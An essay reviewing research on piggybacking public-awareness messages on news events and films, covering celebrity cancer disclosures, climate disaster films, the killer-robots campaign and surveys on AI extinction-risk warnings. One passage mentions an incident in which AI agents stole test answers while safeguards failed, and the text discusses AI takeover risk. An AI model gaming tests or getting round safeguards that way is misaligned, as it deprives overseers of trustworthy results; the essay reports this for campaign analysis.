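Cancer researchers have compared celebrity news with planned campaigns too. In Kaleem and colleagues' figures, searches for lung, pancreatic, cervical, endometrial and brain cancer all peaked after news about a well-known person, and only breast cancer had a regular peak in its official awareness month. However, *The impact of monthly campaigns and other high-profile media coverage* reports significantly more searches for six cancers, including lung and cervical, during their awareness months. Both findings can be right, because Kaleem and colleagues looked for isolated spikes, which a celebrity's death is likely to produce, while a comparison of whole months can detect a small but dependable rise. Campaigners who want that dependable rise may do better with their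 own planned event.

### Why health agencies seldom use these moments

Myrick, Willoughby and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Celebrity and Influencer Illness Disclosures*, call such news "a de facto public health campaign". But Vos, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Celebrity Cancer on Twitter*, found that cancer communicators had yet to use these events systematically on social media. They said this was because the events are hard to recognise while they are happening, and because there had been little research on how they affect online conversation.

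Their own example shows how little time an agency can have to respond. They collected 1.2 million tweets about cancer over nine days in 2016, during which the actor Ben Stiller announced that he had been treated for prostate cancer. Tweets about prostate cancer rose more than expected for two days, so an agency that wanted to add advice on screening had perhaps 48 hours. The largest changes were in messages about diagnosis, which suggests people were mostly passing on Stiller's news. Anyone tracking only Google searches would have missed the event, because Kaleem and colleagues found no peak in searches for prostate cancer.

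Other studies found longer periods of interest. Chiu, Lin and He (2017), in *News trends and web search query of HIV/AIDS in Hong Kong*, estimated that searches for HIV peaked about two weeks after newspaper editorials on the subject and returned to normal after about six. Some other event may have prompted both the editorials and the searches.

The public response also depends on how famous the person is. UNC Lineberger's *Media coverage of celebrity cancer cases impacts public awareness and cancer screening* describes large increases in searches for pancreatic cancer after the death of Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, and the illness of the actor Patrick Swayze. News that Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a Supreme Court justice, had the same disease had hardly any effect. An agency that responded to every announcement would waste much of its effort, but one that waited to see which drew the most attention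 might be too late. Search data could help, because searches for HIV tests closely tracked sales of the kits in the Sheen case, and Google publishes search figures much faster than shops or clinics publish theirs.

When no health agency steps in, readers may learn very little from the coverage. Biancovilli, Makszin and colleagues (2022), in *Celebrities and Breast Cancer*, examined 1,594 English-language news stories about breast cancer that people had shared at least 1,000 times on social media in a year. Stories that mentioned a celebrity tended to be shared more, but they contained much less useful information:

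| Share of stories that mention | With a celebrity (262 stories) | Without (1,332 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Early detection or screening | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| A scientific paper or an expert | 3.4% | 36.8% |

About five of the celebrity stories mentioned prevention. The most popular celebrity story, about the return of the actress Shannen Doherty's cancer, had more than 356,000 shares. It did not mention prevention or early diagnosis, quote an expert or link to a scientific article. The sample included only popular stories, so it may have missed celebrity stories that explained more but didn't spread. Stories can also reach a huge audience without a celebrity. The most shared story overall, with 1.8 million shares, was about a patient in a vaccine trial.

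The research has a similar gap. *Public Figure Announcements About Cancer and Opportunities for Cancer Communication* (Noar, Willoughby and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 19 studies of 11 public figures and found fairly consistent effects, most of them short-lived. Fifteen of the studies measured behaviour, ten media coverage and eight information seeking, but the review's summary of outcomes does not mention knowledge. Borzekowski's survey is therefore unusual in measuring knowledge, and it would be unwise to assume that people learn as little from every celebrity health announcement as they did from Jolie's.

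### Heatwaves, floods and climate change

Climate campaigners have a harder task than health agencies, and one more like warning people about AI. Someone in a heatwave cannot tell from the heat alone that the climate is changing, and no clinic can protect them from the next heatwave. For years, scientists also made this harder when a storm or heatwave was in the news by telling reporters that nobody could blame any single event on climate change.

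Rapid attribution studies allow a better answer. Scientists first define the event, for example as the highest three-day average temperature over a particular region. They use weather records to estimate how likely it is in today's climate, then use climate models and past trends to estimate how likely it would have been without human-caused warming. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability ratio. If a heatwave now has a 5 per cent chance in any year and would have had a 1 per cent chance without that warming, the ratio is 5, and the scientists say that warming made it five times as likely.

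World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, can do this while an event is still in the news. After extreme heat struck the north-western United States and western Canada in late June 2021, the group concluded by 7 July that the heatwave would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming, which made it at least 150 times more likely. It could work this quickly because it had agreed on its method and prepared its models in advance. Its findings are more credible because it also reports when warming mattered little, as it did later that year for a drought in Madagascar.

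It is less clear that extreme weather changes many minds. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers and found some support for a weak effect of local temperatures and extreme events on opinion, but the studies measured weather and opinion in so many different ways that they were hard to compare.

Politics seems to explain some of the variation. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) studied votes on environmental measures in California and found that support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in places within five kilometres of a recent wildfire. Nearly all of this increase came from Democratic areas, probably because the fires mainly influenced people who already connected them with climate change.

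Two surveys also suggest that this connection matters. Ogunbode and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in Britain after the severe floods of winter 2013–14. People who had experienced the floods felt more threatened by climate change only if they thought it had contributed to the flooding. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries and found that those who linked extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support climate policies. Living through most kinds of extreme weather did not by itself predict support.

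These results are encouraging for campaigners who want to explain the link while an event is in the news, but surveys like these can't show that an explanation would work. People who already worry about the climate are more likely to blame climate change for a flood, so their worry may lead them to see the link, rather than result from it. Experiments can test which causes the other. In one by Chapman and Lickel (2016), participants read about a famine after a severe drought, and some were told that climate change had caused the drought. Climate sceptics who were told this found more reasons not to help the victims than sceptics who weren't. The experiment was about aid rather than belief in climate change, but it suggests that naming the cause can put off the readers campaigners most need to persuade.

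Most of this research measures concern, votes or support for policies. Someone could become more worried about the climate after a heatwave and still wrongly think that warming causes every hot day. An attribution study gives journalists a number they can use to correct this mistake, provided they explain what the number means.

### What AI campaigners could offer in such a moment

The health cases that went well offered people a clear action to take, easy access to reliable information, and advice that experts had prepared beforehand. British women could ask their doctor for a referral, readers of Jolie's article could click on a fact sheet, and American viewers worried about HIV could buy a test kit. AI campaigners have some of this.

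Campaigners can also give people something to do. After the Hugging Face attack, Pause IA asked people to write to their member of parliament and gave them a draft, which made writing about as easy as buying an HIV test kit. The reward is much less direct, though, because a test gives the person an answer, while a letter achieves something only if many other people write and politicians respond. It may also matter more whether the writer understands the danger. Clinic staff could correct a woman who came in with a muddled idea of her risk, but nobody will correct thousands of people who ask their representatives to stop killer robots, and they may get a law against the wrong thing. Campaigners can reduce this problem by drafting a precise request, as long as people don't replace it with their own idea of the danger.

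There are plenty of explanations of AI risk, including the Future of Life Institute's FAQ and MIRI's online answers to objections, but campaigners wrote them, so a sceptical reader has good reason to want another source. The National Cancer Institute could publish a fact sheet on BRCA1 that most doctors would accept, because doctors broadly agree about it. AI experts disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility, so a fact sheet that most of them would accept would have to describe that disagreement.

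No one can produce a probability ratio for AI, either. Climate scientists have long records of hot days and models they can run with and without warming, but there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate how much more likely the Hugging Face attack made a future one. The nearest equivalent is an independent investigation of the incident, such as METR's, which can establish what the AI agents did and which safeguards failed. Campaigners who link to it let readers check what happened, but they still need a separate argument connecting the theft of test answers to the risk of human extinction.

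AI campaigners' main strength is speed. Soares and others were commenting on the attack within days, while cancer communicators with far better information had rarely managed anything systematic. But the campaigners mostly lack evidence about what their audience took in. Borzekowski's team questioned people within three weeks of Jolie's article, and Ayers and his colleagues started work on the morning of Sheen's interview. *Artificial* opens in America on Christmas Day, so anyone who wants to know what it teaches viewers about AI has time to write survey questions and ask the public some of them before then.

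## Do disaster films make people believe the danger?

Climate researchers have already surveyed cinema audiences in this way. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic and starts a new ice age within days. A wave floods Manhattan, and storms freeze everything beneath them. The hero is a climatologist whose warnings the American vice president has ignored. The film took nearly $70 million in its first four days (Svoboda, 2024, *The Enduring Influence Of "The Day After Tomorrow," 20 Years Later*), and researchers in America, Britain, Germany and Japan studied its effects on viewers.

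The plot had some scientific basis. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) compared the film's claims with the research and judged that scientists disputed a shutdown of the current but could not rule it out. It rated a resulting ice age as very improbable or false, and sudden temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit as false. Anyone who used the film to warn about climate change had to separate the real danger from the film's impossible version of it, as AI campaigners have to do with Skynet.

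Many people tried to use the film *The Day After Tomorrow* to communicate about climate change. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006), a study of the public debate around the film, lists Greenpeace, the Union of Concerned Scientists and several research centres among the groups that built websites to answer viewers' questions. Parker, reporting for Voice of America, described a broad coalition using the film to criticise President Bush's climate policy. In London, the British government's chief scientific adviser and three other experts discussed the film's science with journalists at a Science Media Centre briefing, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*. Wallace Broecker, who had first linked ocean currents to abrupt changes in climate, called the film "wolf-crying science" but conceded that no researcher would refuse "an opening to get our message out".

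### What American viewers believed

The best-known study came from Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs Yale University's programme on climate change communication. The National Science Foundation (2004) funded it with $98,000 to test whether the film *The Day After Tomorrow* would replace Americans' idea of gradual warming with one of abrupt catastrophe. Leiserowitz's later essay, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, describes three national surveys: one a week before the release, one three weeks after it and one four months later.

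Among people who had seen the film, 83 per cent said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not. More than 80 per cent of viewers expected warming to bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policies and more likely to say they would change their behaviour.

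The original article, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), covers only the first two surveys, so these figures probably describe opinion roughly three weeks after the film's release. It also reports that both groups expressed a lot of concern about the climate, but fewer people actively worried about it. This difference may explain why Americans told pollsters that the problem was serious but ranked it below most others.

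The film may not have caused the 11-point gap, because people chose whether to see it. Those who already feared global warming had more reason to go, especially with environmental groups promoting the film. The communication researcher Matthew Nisbet, writing for Big Think, pointed to the same problem with two other films of 2004. Strongly religious people went to see *The Passion of the Christ* and came away with their faith strengthened, but few non-religious people went. The other film was *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on Bush. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Fahrenheit 9/11 Viewers and Limbaugh Listeners About Equal in Size*, 41 per cent of the film's viewers said it had lowered their opinion of Bush, but three-fifths of those people were already Democrats.

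Leiserowitz reduced this problem by adjusting for viewers' politics and demographics, and still found differences. In effect, the adjustment compares a young Democrat who saw the film with a young Democrat who did not. It cannot account for anything the survey did not measure, such as how much each had already read about melting glaciers.

A blockbuster's audience is probably less self-selected than a campaigning film's. At a cinema in Norwich, England, 74 per cent of people who came to see *The Day After Tomorrow* said they had liked the trailer, and only 5 per cent mentioned an interest in films about the climate or environment. In Germany, 36 per cent gave the climate as a reason for seeing it. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action?*, found a very different audience in Edinburgh for *The Age of Stupid*, which mixes documentary footage with scenes of a ruined world in 2055. Of the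 people who gave a main reason for coming, 61 per cent cited interest in or concern about climate change. Before the film, 82 per cent of viewers were already "very concerned" about climate change, and afterwards 83 per cent were. Campaigners who fill cinemas with their own supporters, as MIRI risked doing for *The AI Doc*, should expect a similarly small change.

Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have changed national opinion only slightly. Leiserowitz puts the audience at about 10 per cent of the population. If 72 per cent of everyone else was concerned, the national figure would be:

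(0.10 × 83) + (0.90 × 72) = 73.1 per cent

That is 1.1 points higher than if nobody had seen the film. If half of the gap came from who chose to see it, the film added only about half a point. But 1.1 per cent of Americans was still about three million people, a large gain for campaigners who had not paid for the film.

A typical national poll of about a thousand people could not detect a change that small, because chance alone could produce a difference of 3 points. In Gallup (2007), the share of Americans who thought the effects of global warming had already begun rose by that amount, from 51 per cent in March 2003 to 54 per cent in March 2005. The share who worried "a great deal" rose from 28 to 36 per cent between 2003 and 2006, but Gallup has no figure for 2005, and Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans during that period.

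The calculation also leaves out people who never saw the film but read about it. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Climate change à la Hollywood* credits the publicity with a "mini boom" in attention to the climate, including among people who had taken little interest before. If coverage made non-viewers more concerned too, comparing them with viewers would understate the film's effect. So the true effect could be larger or smaller than 1.1 points, although nothing in the surveys suggests it was many times larger.

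### The same people before and after

Pre-post studies avoid comparing two different groups by surveying the same people twice. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) reports one carried out in the foyer of the Norwich cinema over eight days in June 2004. Of the 404 people who filled in a questionnaire before the film, 301 completed a nearly identical one afterwards. The interviewers said they came from the University of East Anglia but did not mention its climate research centre, so as not to encourage people to overstate their environmental concern.

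Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a rise would very rarely occur by chance, but it is small, about 5 per cent of the width of the scale. Concern stayed the same for most viewers, rose for 26 per cent and fell for 12 per cent.

Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film is not about. Their concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not clearly change. They seem to have left the cinema with a broader unease about what people are doing to the planet.

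At the same time, their average estimate of how likely the danger was fell from 5.55 to 5.32, on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"). Lowe and colleagues don't print the question, so it isn't clear exactly what viewers were estimating. The results describe it as whether people would experience climate change within their own lifetime, but the summary describes it as the likelihood of extreme events caused by climate change. This matters because the drop could mean that viewers correctly became less sure that New York will freeze solid, or that they became less sure, against the evidence, that the climate will change at all.

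Another question, asked only after the film, was about sudden climate change as the film showed it. The average answer was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so viewers gave an impossible sequence of events roughly even odds. At the same time, they became slightly more doubtful about a danger supported by much better evidence.

A month later, eleven of the viewers discussed the film in three small groups, and their comments help explain how concern could rise while the expected likelihood fell. One viewer found that the pictures made climate change "more real than just going down a page of statistics", but complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". This viewer thought the film would have had more effect if people had known how scientific it was. The film had given them a vivid idea of how bad a disaster would be but made it harder to judge how likely one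 was.

Other viewers did not believe the film. One thought it had conveyed the science badly and asked, "How can you freeze the world in a day?" Another called it "unreal" and thought it would make people see the danger as "a million miles away". Several compared it with what they would expect from the BBC, which they trusted more than Hollywood on science.

The two changes may also have come from different people. Some viewers could have become more concerned, raising one average, while others became more doubtful, lowering the other. Lowe and colleagues do not report how many viewers changed in both ways, and eleven volunteers are too few to show which explanation is right.

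Reusswig and colleagues carried out a larger study of the same kind in six German cities, matching the answers of 1,118 people before and after the film. They expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, and found the opposite:

| How likely is global climate change? | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
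| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

This question was about climate change in general and didn't mention the film's storms or any date, so the fall is harder to explain as sensible disbelief in an instant ice age. The interviewers had also said they worked for a climate research institute, which if anything would have encouraged people to call climate change probable.

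Reusswig and colleagues suggest that the film confused people who already understood climate change roughly correctly. These viewers expected slow warming that would mostly harm distant countries, but the film showed a sudden freeze in New York. If they took that to be climate change, they may have become less sure it would happen. The researchers admit that this is speculative, but another survey result supports it. Only about 10 per cent of viewers dismissed the film as pure fiction, while about 80 per cent thought it exaggerated a scientifically sound core, so most had some reason to revise their ideas.

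Only 10 per cent of the German viewers said they had learned nothing new from the film, and 14 per cent said they had learned a lot. Of the examples they gave of what they had learned, 19 per cent concerned the role of ocean currents, which do affect the climate. Another 15 per cent concerned rapid cooling or a new ice age, which many viewers had presumably picked up from the film's least accurate scenes. People's own reports of learning are therefore poor evidence of understanding.

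A second British team, Andrew Balmford of Cambridge and colleagues, measured understanding more directly by surveying some filmgoers before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog post about their letter to *Science*, those who had seen the film wanted to spend more on limiting greenhouse gases but were less likely to understand the science. Balmford's team concluded that the film had raised concern "at the price of reducing public understanding".

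Balmford's team questioned different people before and after the film, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. The Norwich and German studies questioned the same people both times, so the first questionnaire may have influenced answers to the second, and neither study had a comparison group. Despite their somewhat different flaws, all three studies found that viewers were less sure of the danger or understood it less well after the film.

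### How far the American and European results conflict

Viewers were more concerned in both the American and British studies, but the findings on belief seem to conflict. American viewers were more likely than other people to expect dangerous weather, while the people in Norwich lowered their estimates after seeing the film.

The two studies may disagree largely because they asked different questions. Leiserowitz asked about particular effects, such as more intense weather over 50 years, and compared viewers with people who hadn't seen the film. Lowe and colleagues apparently asked about viewers' own lifetimes and compared their answers before and after the film on a single evening. A person could easily leave the cinema thinking that storms will get worse by 2054 but that nothing dramatic will happen to them. Self-selection could explain the rest of the disagreement. If Americans who went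 to the film already expected worse weather, they could have become a little less sure while watching it and still been more convinced than non-viewers three weeks later.

Audiences in the countries may also have started with different beliefs. Before the film, 91 per cent of the German audience already thought climate change was very or rather probable, so far more viewers could become less sure of it than could be newly convinced. Leiserowitz thought many Americans saw climate change as a slow process that might become dangerous in the distant future, and a film about sudden disaster could correct that view.

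American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start a new ice age. Leiserowitz presents this as perhaps the most telling sign of the film's influence, and it does show that people absorbed the plot. But Reusswig and colleagues considered the ice age very improbable or false, so believing in it is closer to the loss of understanding that Balmford found than to a success. Someone who wanted Americans to take climate change seriously could have welcomed the extra concern, but would have had to correct some of the beliefs that came with it.

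### When people go looking for facts

Campaigners hoped to make that correction through their websites. *Finding the Teachable Moment* (Hart and Leiserowitz, 2009) examined visits to six sites about global warming between 1 April and 30 June 2004. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the Environmental Defense Fund and a group of activist organisations ran their sites throughout this period. Johns Hopkins University, the National Snow and Ice Data Center and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution opened theirs on or near the film's release date.

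Visits were above their usual level from 18 May, 10 days before the release, until 16 June, 19 days after it. People began looking for information before they could have seen the film, so the trailers and news coverage must have prompted them. The Snow and Ice Data Center and Woods Hole waited for the release and missed the first week of this interest.

The early visitors are especially valuable to a campaigner because they can read an accurate account before they see a different one in the film. They are also easy to plan for, since the release date is known in advance. Cancer communicators had perhaps two days to respond to Ben Stiller's unexpected news, whereas the climate groups had about a month of raised interest and knew roughly when it would start. If *Artificial* follows the same pattern on a smaller scale, people will start looking for information about OpenAI and its critics around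 15 December.

Hart and Leiserowitz counted website visits, so their data do not identify the visitors or measure what they understood when they left. The Norwich and German surveys did not separate viewers who had read a campaigner's explanation from those who had only seen the film. The studies therefore measure the effect of the film much better than the effect of piggybacking on it. The websites may well have undone the damage for the people who used them, but it is equally possible that those people were already well informed.

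Researchers could easily have tested this by giving half of the Norwich audience a page of facts on the way out, then asking everyone the same questions a few days later. Comments from the focus groups suggest what to put on the page. One participant complained that the film "finished without telling you what you could actually do", and thought a BBC production would have ended with a suggestion. The forum members who wanted a closing caption on *Don't Look Up* had a similar idea, but their caption would have stated how likely the danger was.

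### A comet and some zombies

*Don't Look Up*, which Netflix released in December 2021, makes the campaigner's task harder in one respect, because its director, Adam McKay, intended the comet as a metaphor for climate change and viewers have to recognise the comparison before they can learn anything from it. Netflix counted more than 150 million hours of viewing in the week after Christmas, but that figure cannot show how many viewers made the connection and how many saw only a warning about comets or a joke about politicians and television.

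The comparison could also mislead someone who did recognise it. The astronomers in the film know almost exactly when the comet will arrive, and governments could deflect it with a single mission, whereas climate change has no arrival date and no single remedy. A useful audience survey would include questions about what viewers thought the comet stood for, how the real danger differs from it, and how concerned they were. If the survey measured only concern, a rise would not show whether viewers understood the danger, as was also the case in Norwich.

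In May 2011 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a blog post with instructions for surviving a zombie apocalypse. The instructions were ordinary emergency advice, such as storing water, food and medicine and agreeing on a place for the family to meet. The joke was that anyone ready for zombies would also be ready for a hurricane or an earthquake. So many people tried to read the post that the blog crashed.

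The CDC used the general popularity of zombies rather than a particular film's release, so this is piggybacking only in a loose sense. It also had an advantage over the climate groups because its staff wrote the whole message, and readers already knew that the zombies were fictional and the advice about supplies such as bottled water was real.

In an experiment published in 2015, Julia Daisy Fraustino and Liang Ma found that people who read the humorous zombie message reported weaker intentions to protect themselves than people who read a conventional message about preparing for disasters. One plausible reason is that a funny message makes the disaster seem less serious.

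This is a warning about humour, but it doesn't show that the campaign did more harm than good. Fraustino and Ma compared the joke with a serious message, but most of the people who visited the CDC's blog would probably never have opened a serious one. If 10 per cent of readers packed an emergency kit after reading plain advice, and only 5 per cent did after reading the zombie version, the zombie version would still lead to more kits as long as it had more than twice as many readers. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, and nobody knows how many kits the campaign produced.

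### Which fears came true

Before *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, people who took climate change seriously worried that it would backfire in several ways. Janet Sawin of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, feared that viewers would find the film so extreme that they stopped worrying, and that sceptics would become more sceptical. This partly happened. Viewers in Norwich and Germany thought the danger less likely afterwards, but few switched between thinking it probable and thinking it improbable. In Germany, 78 people switched from probable to improbable, and 51 switched the other way. Most of the drop in confidence came from people who went from very sure to fairly sure. Of the 99 people who answered the question again by telephone about four weeks later, 48 had thought climate change very probable before the film, 30 thought so just after it, and 33 thought so when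 telephoned.

There was little sign in 2004 of the helplessness that some researchers expect frightening pictures to cause. When the German viewers chose between possible messages of the film, 82 per cent picked the need to save the climate, and about 10 per cent picked the message that nothing could be done. Viewers also became more optimistic about people's ability to limit climate change. In Norwich, fewer than 5 per cent said there was no point in doing anything. *The Age of Stupid* had a more mixed effect. On average, its viewers felt more able to do something about climate change, but 11 per cent said they were less convinced that there was any point in cutting their own emissions, and 15 per cent felt more confused about what they could do.

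Willingness to act did not fall either. Howell compared five studies of *The Day After Tomorrow* and found that the American, the Japanese and one of the British studies reported more motivation to act, while the other two found no change. None of the five checked whether viewers then acted. In Norwich, 44 per cent said they would try to do more, but only 3 per cent planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. One focus group member had started recycling more, though recycling does little to protect the North Atlantic current, whose shutdown causes the disaster in the film.

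The German audience drew a more political lesson. After seeing the film, they thought governments and businesses should play an even larger role in protecting the climate, and individual citizens a smaller one. Reusswig and colleagues saw this as a drawback because they wanted people to change their own habits too. Campaigners who want new laws might welcome it.

Some scientists also feared that the film would be easy for their opponents to attack, and opponents did attack it. *Cinematic Arguments* quotes Paul Driessen, a critic of climate policy, who accused the film of combining horror with propaganda. But nobody measured whether such attacks persuaded anyone who would otherwise have trusted climate scientists.

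The environmental writer Bill McKibben worried that if people learned to fear global warming because it would send a wave over the Statue of Liberty, "anything less will seem… not so bad". A questionnaire in a cinema foyer could not detect that harm, because it would appear only years later, when people saw a real flood on the news and thought it minor compared with the film.

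## How audiences respond to warnings about AI

Almost everyone who hears a warning about AI has already seen a murderous machine on screen. The journalist Kelsey Piper fears that this makes the warning sound ridiculous, while skluug thinks campaigners lose more by denying that the risk resembles the fiction. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, of the University of Massachusetts, have tested a similar question on the American public. They studied autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people respond to warnings about machines that escape control.

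### "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons"

In April 2013 a coalition of humanitarian groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Critics had already accused them of scare tactics. The next month Carpenter tested the accusation in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Half answered questions that described autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half answered questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". Carpenter reported on the politics blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40 per cent of Americans strongly opposed the weapons, and with either wording a majority supported a campaign to ban them.

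With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of five or six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. People who read the dry wording may also have thought of science fiction, since a machine that chooses whom to kill may remind them of the Terminator even if the wording doesn't mention it.

The survey also asked people which hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered this before the weapons questions, so they had films in mind when they gave their opinions, and half answered it afterwards. In *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for the public on the political science website Good Authority, Carpenter reported that neither this reminder nor having seen *The Terminator* made a significant difference to those opinions.

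Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018, apparently of the same survey, and summarised it for Good Authority. Again, neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Only the most devoted viewers reacted this way, and there were too few of them to change the average.

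The devoted viewers became more opposed to the weapons after a reminder of killer-robot films, though if Piper is right, the reminder should have made people take the weapons less seriously. However, researchers who find no effect in a whole sample and then examine its subgroups will sometimes find one by luck, so campaigners shouldn't rely on this result until someone replicates it. Watching science fiction also doesn't seem to turn people against AI in general. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative American sample and found that people who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI.

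Carpenter's survey did not ask whether people found the campaigners credible, which is closer to Piper's concern. A reader of the first report similarly argued that a comic-book name made the issue easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that the survey was meant to detect an effect in either direction and had found little effect either way.

According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, American experiments suggest that support for these weapons depends on the context, although many of the scenarios involve terrorist targets, which may raise approval. Since opinion seems to shift with context, the label probably failed to change people's views because it told them nothing new, rather than because their minds were made up.

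A warning about existential risk is harder to believe than a warning about weapons. People already know that weapons can kill, and most respondents who opposed them gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for someone to be accountable for mistakes. To accept a warning about loss of control, people have to believe a forecast about the successors of products they use to write emails, so ridicule could do more damage to such a warning. The survey is also more than 13 years old, and respondents answered it nine years before ChatGPT was released.

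### How arms campaigners handled the films

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading arms campaigners and attended their main events. Many of the campaigners had tried to avoid being associated with fiction. Carpenter wrote in Good Authority in 2014 that humanitarian groups at first turned away the scientists who asked them for help, partly because they worried that people would see the issue as science fiction. By the time the groups launched a campaign, press coverage was already full of *Terminator* references, and they adopted the term "killer robots" partly in self-defence. Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, said, "If someone calls you a name you make it your armor."

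Apart from the name, the campaigners mostly avoided Hollywood imagery. Their logo showed gears and crosshairs, and their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, none of them mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in their speeches. Only supporters of the weapons brought up science fiction, and they used it to dismiss the campaign as hype.

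Editors added references to the films anyway. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the Geneva meeting with a still from *RoboCop* and a headline about Judgment Day, a phrase from the title of the second *Terminator* film. People who had written opinion pieces about the weapons told Carpenter they were dismayed by the Hollywood pictures that appeared beside their articles.

The campaign did use a film at least once. In February 2014, the month a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". She also repeatedly told journalists that the campaign was not talking about the Terminator. A campaigner can find a useful question in one film and reject the picture of AI in another without contradiction.

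Campaigners told Carpenter that the name was always meant more to get journalists' attention than to frighten the public, and it seems to have worked. The survey found no measurable harm to public opinion, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use a film as a news peg. But the supporters of the weapons who brought up Hollywood in Geneva were speaking to diplomats, and a survey of ordinary Americans can't show whether diplomats were swayed. The campaigners seem to have recognised that these audiences differ. They wrote about killer robots in press releases, but talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with governments and military lawyers.

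### Do warnings raise people's estimates?

Carpenter and Young varied a name and a reminder, while other researchers have given people an actual warning about AI and asked what they believed afterwards.

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read a news article or watched a video, and then estimated it again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised estimates by about 5 percentage points more than articles did.

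The Observatory also asked participants to rank the events most likely to wipe out humanity. Depending on the article or video, between 26 and 64 per cent moved AI up their list or added it, with an average of 40 per cent. The scoring was biased towards finding an effect, because it counted anyone who ranked AI higher the second time as more aware of the risk, but anyone who ranked it lower as unchanged. Even if people had answered at random both times, some would have moved AI up and been counted as successes. The average estimate is a better measure because decreases offset increases.

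The Observatory had no comparison group. Participants answered the same question before and after watching an alarming video, so they could easily have guessed which way the researchers expected their answers to move. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. One reader warned that its American members are unusually liberal and educated. The Observatory did not question participants again later, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last.

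One of the most effective items seems to have been a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking, whose name had been prominent in headlines about the *Transcendence* article. One reader of the results suggested that Hawking's reputation explained the clip's success. Another credited the persuasiveness of its main speaker, the writer James Barrat. The surveys can't separate these explanations, since everyone who watched the clip saw both men.

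The other study took place at a book talk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including the possibility that models trained on human writing are better placed to understand human values. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 of roughly 180 attendees who answered both times, the median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

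The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median is the answer of the middle person, the 45th of 89, so it can only move from one midpoint to another. Just enough people moved up to put the middle person in the 60–80 per cent range, which raised the median by 20 points. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times.

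Most of the movement came from people who had heard little about the subject before:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

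This pattern supports the case for piggybacking. If newcomers are the easiest people to persuade, campaigners should want to reach them, and few newcomers go to book talks about human extinction. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the subject, including one person left out of the table. But that is a small sample, and Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, so people startled by the talk may have underestimated how much they knew before it.

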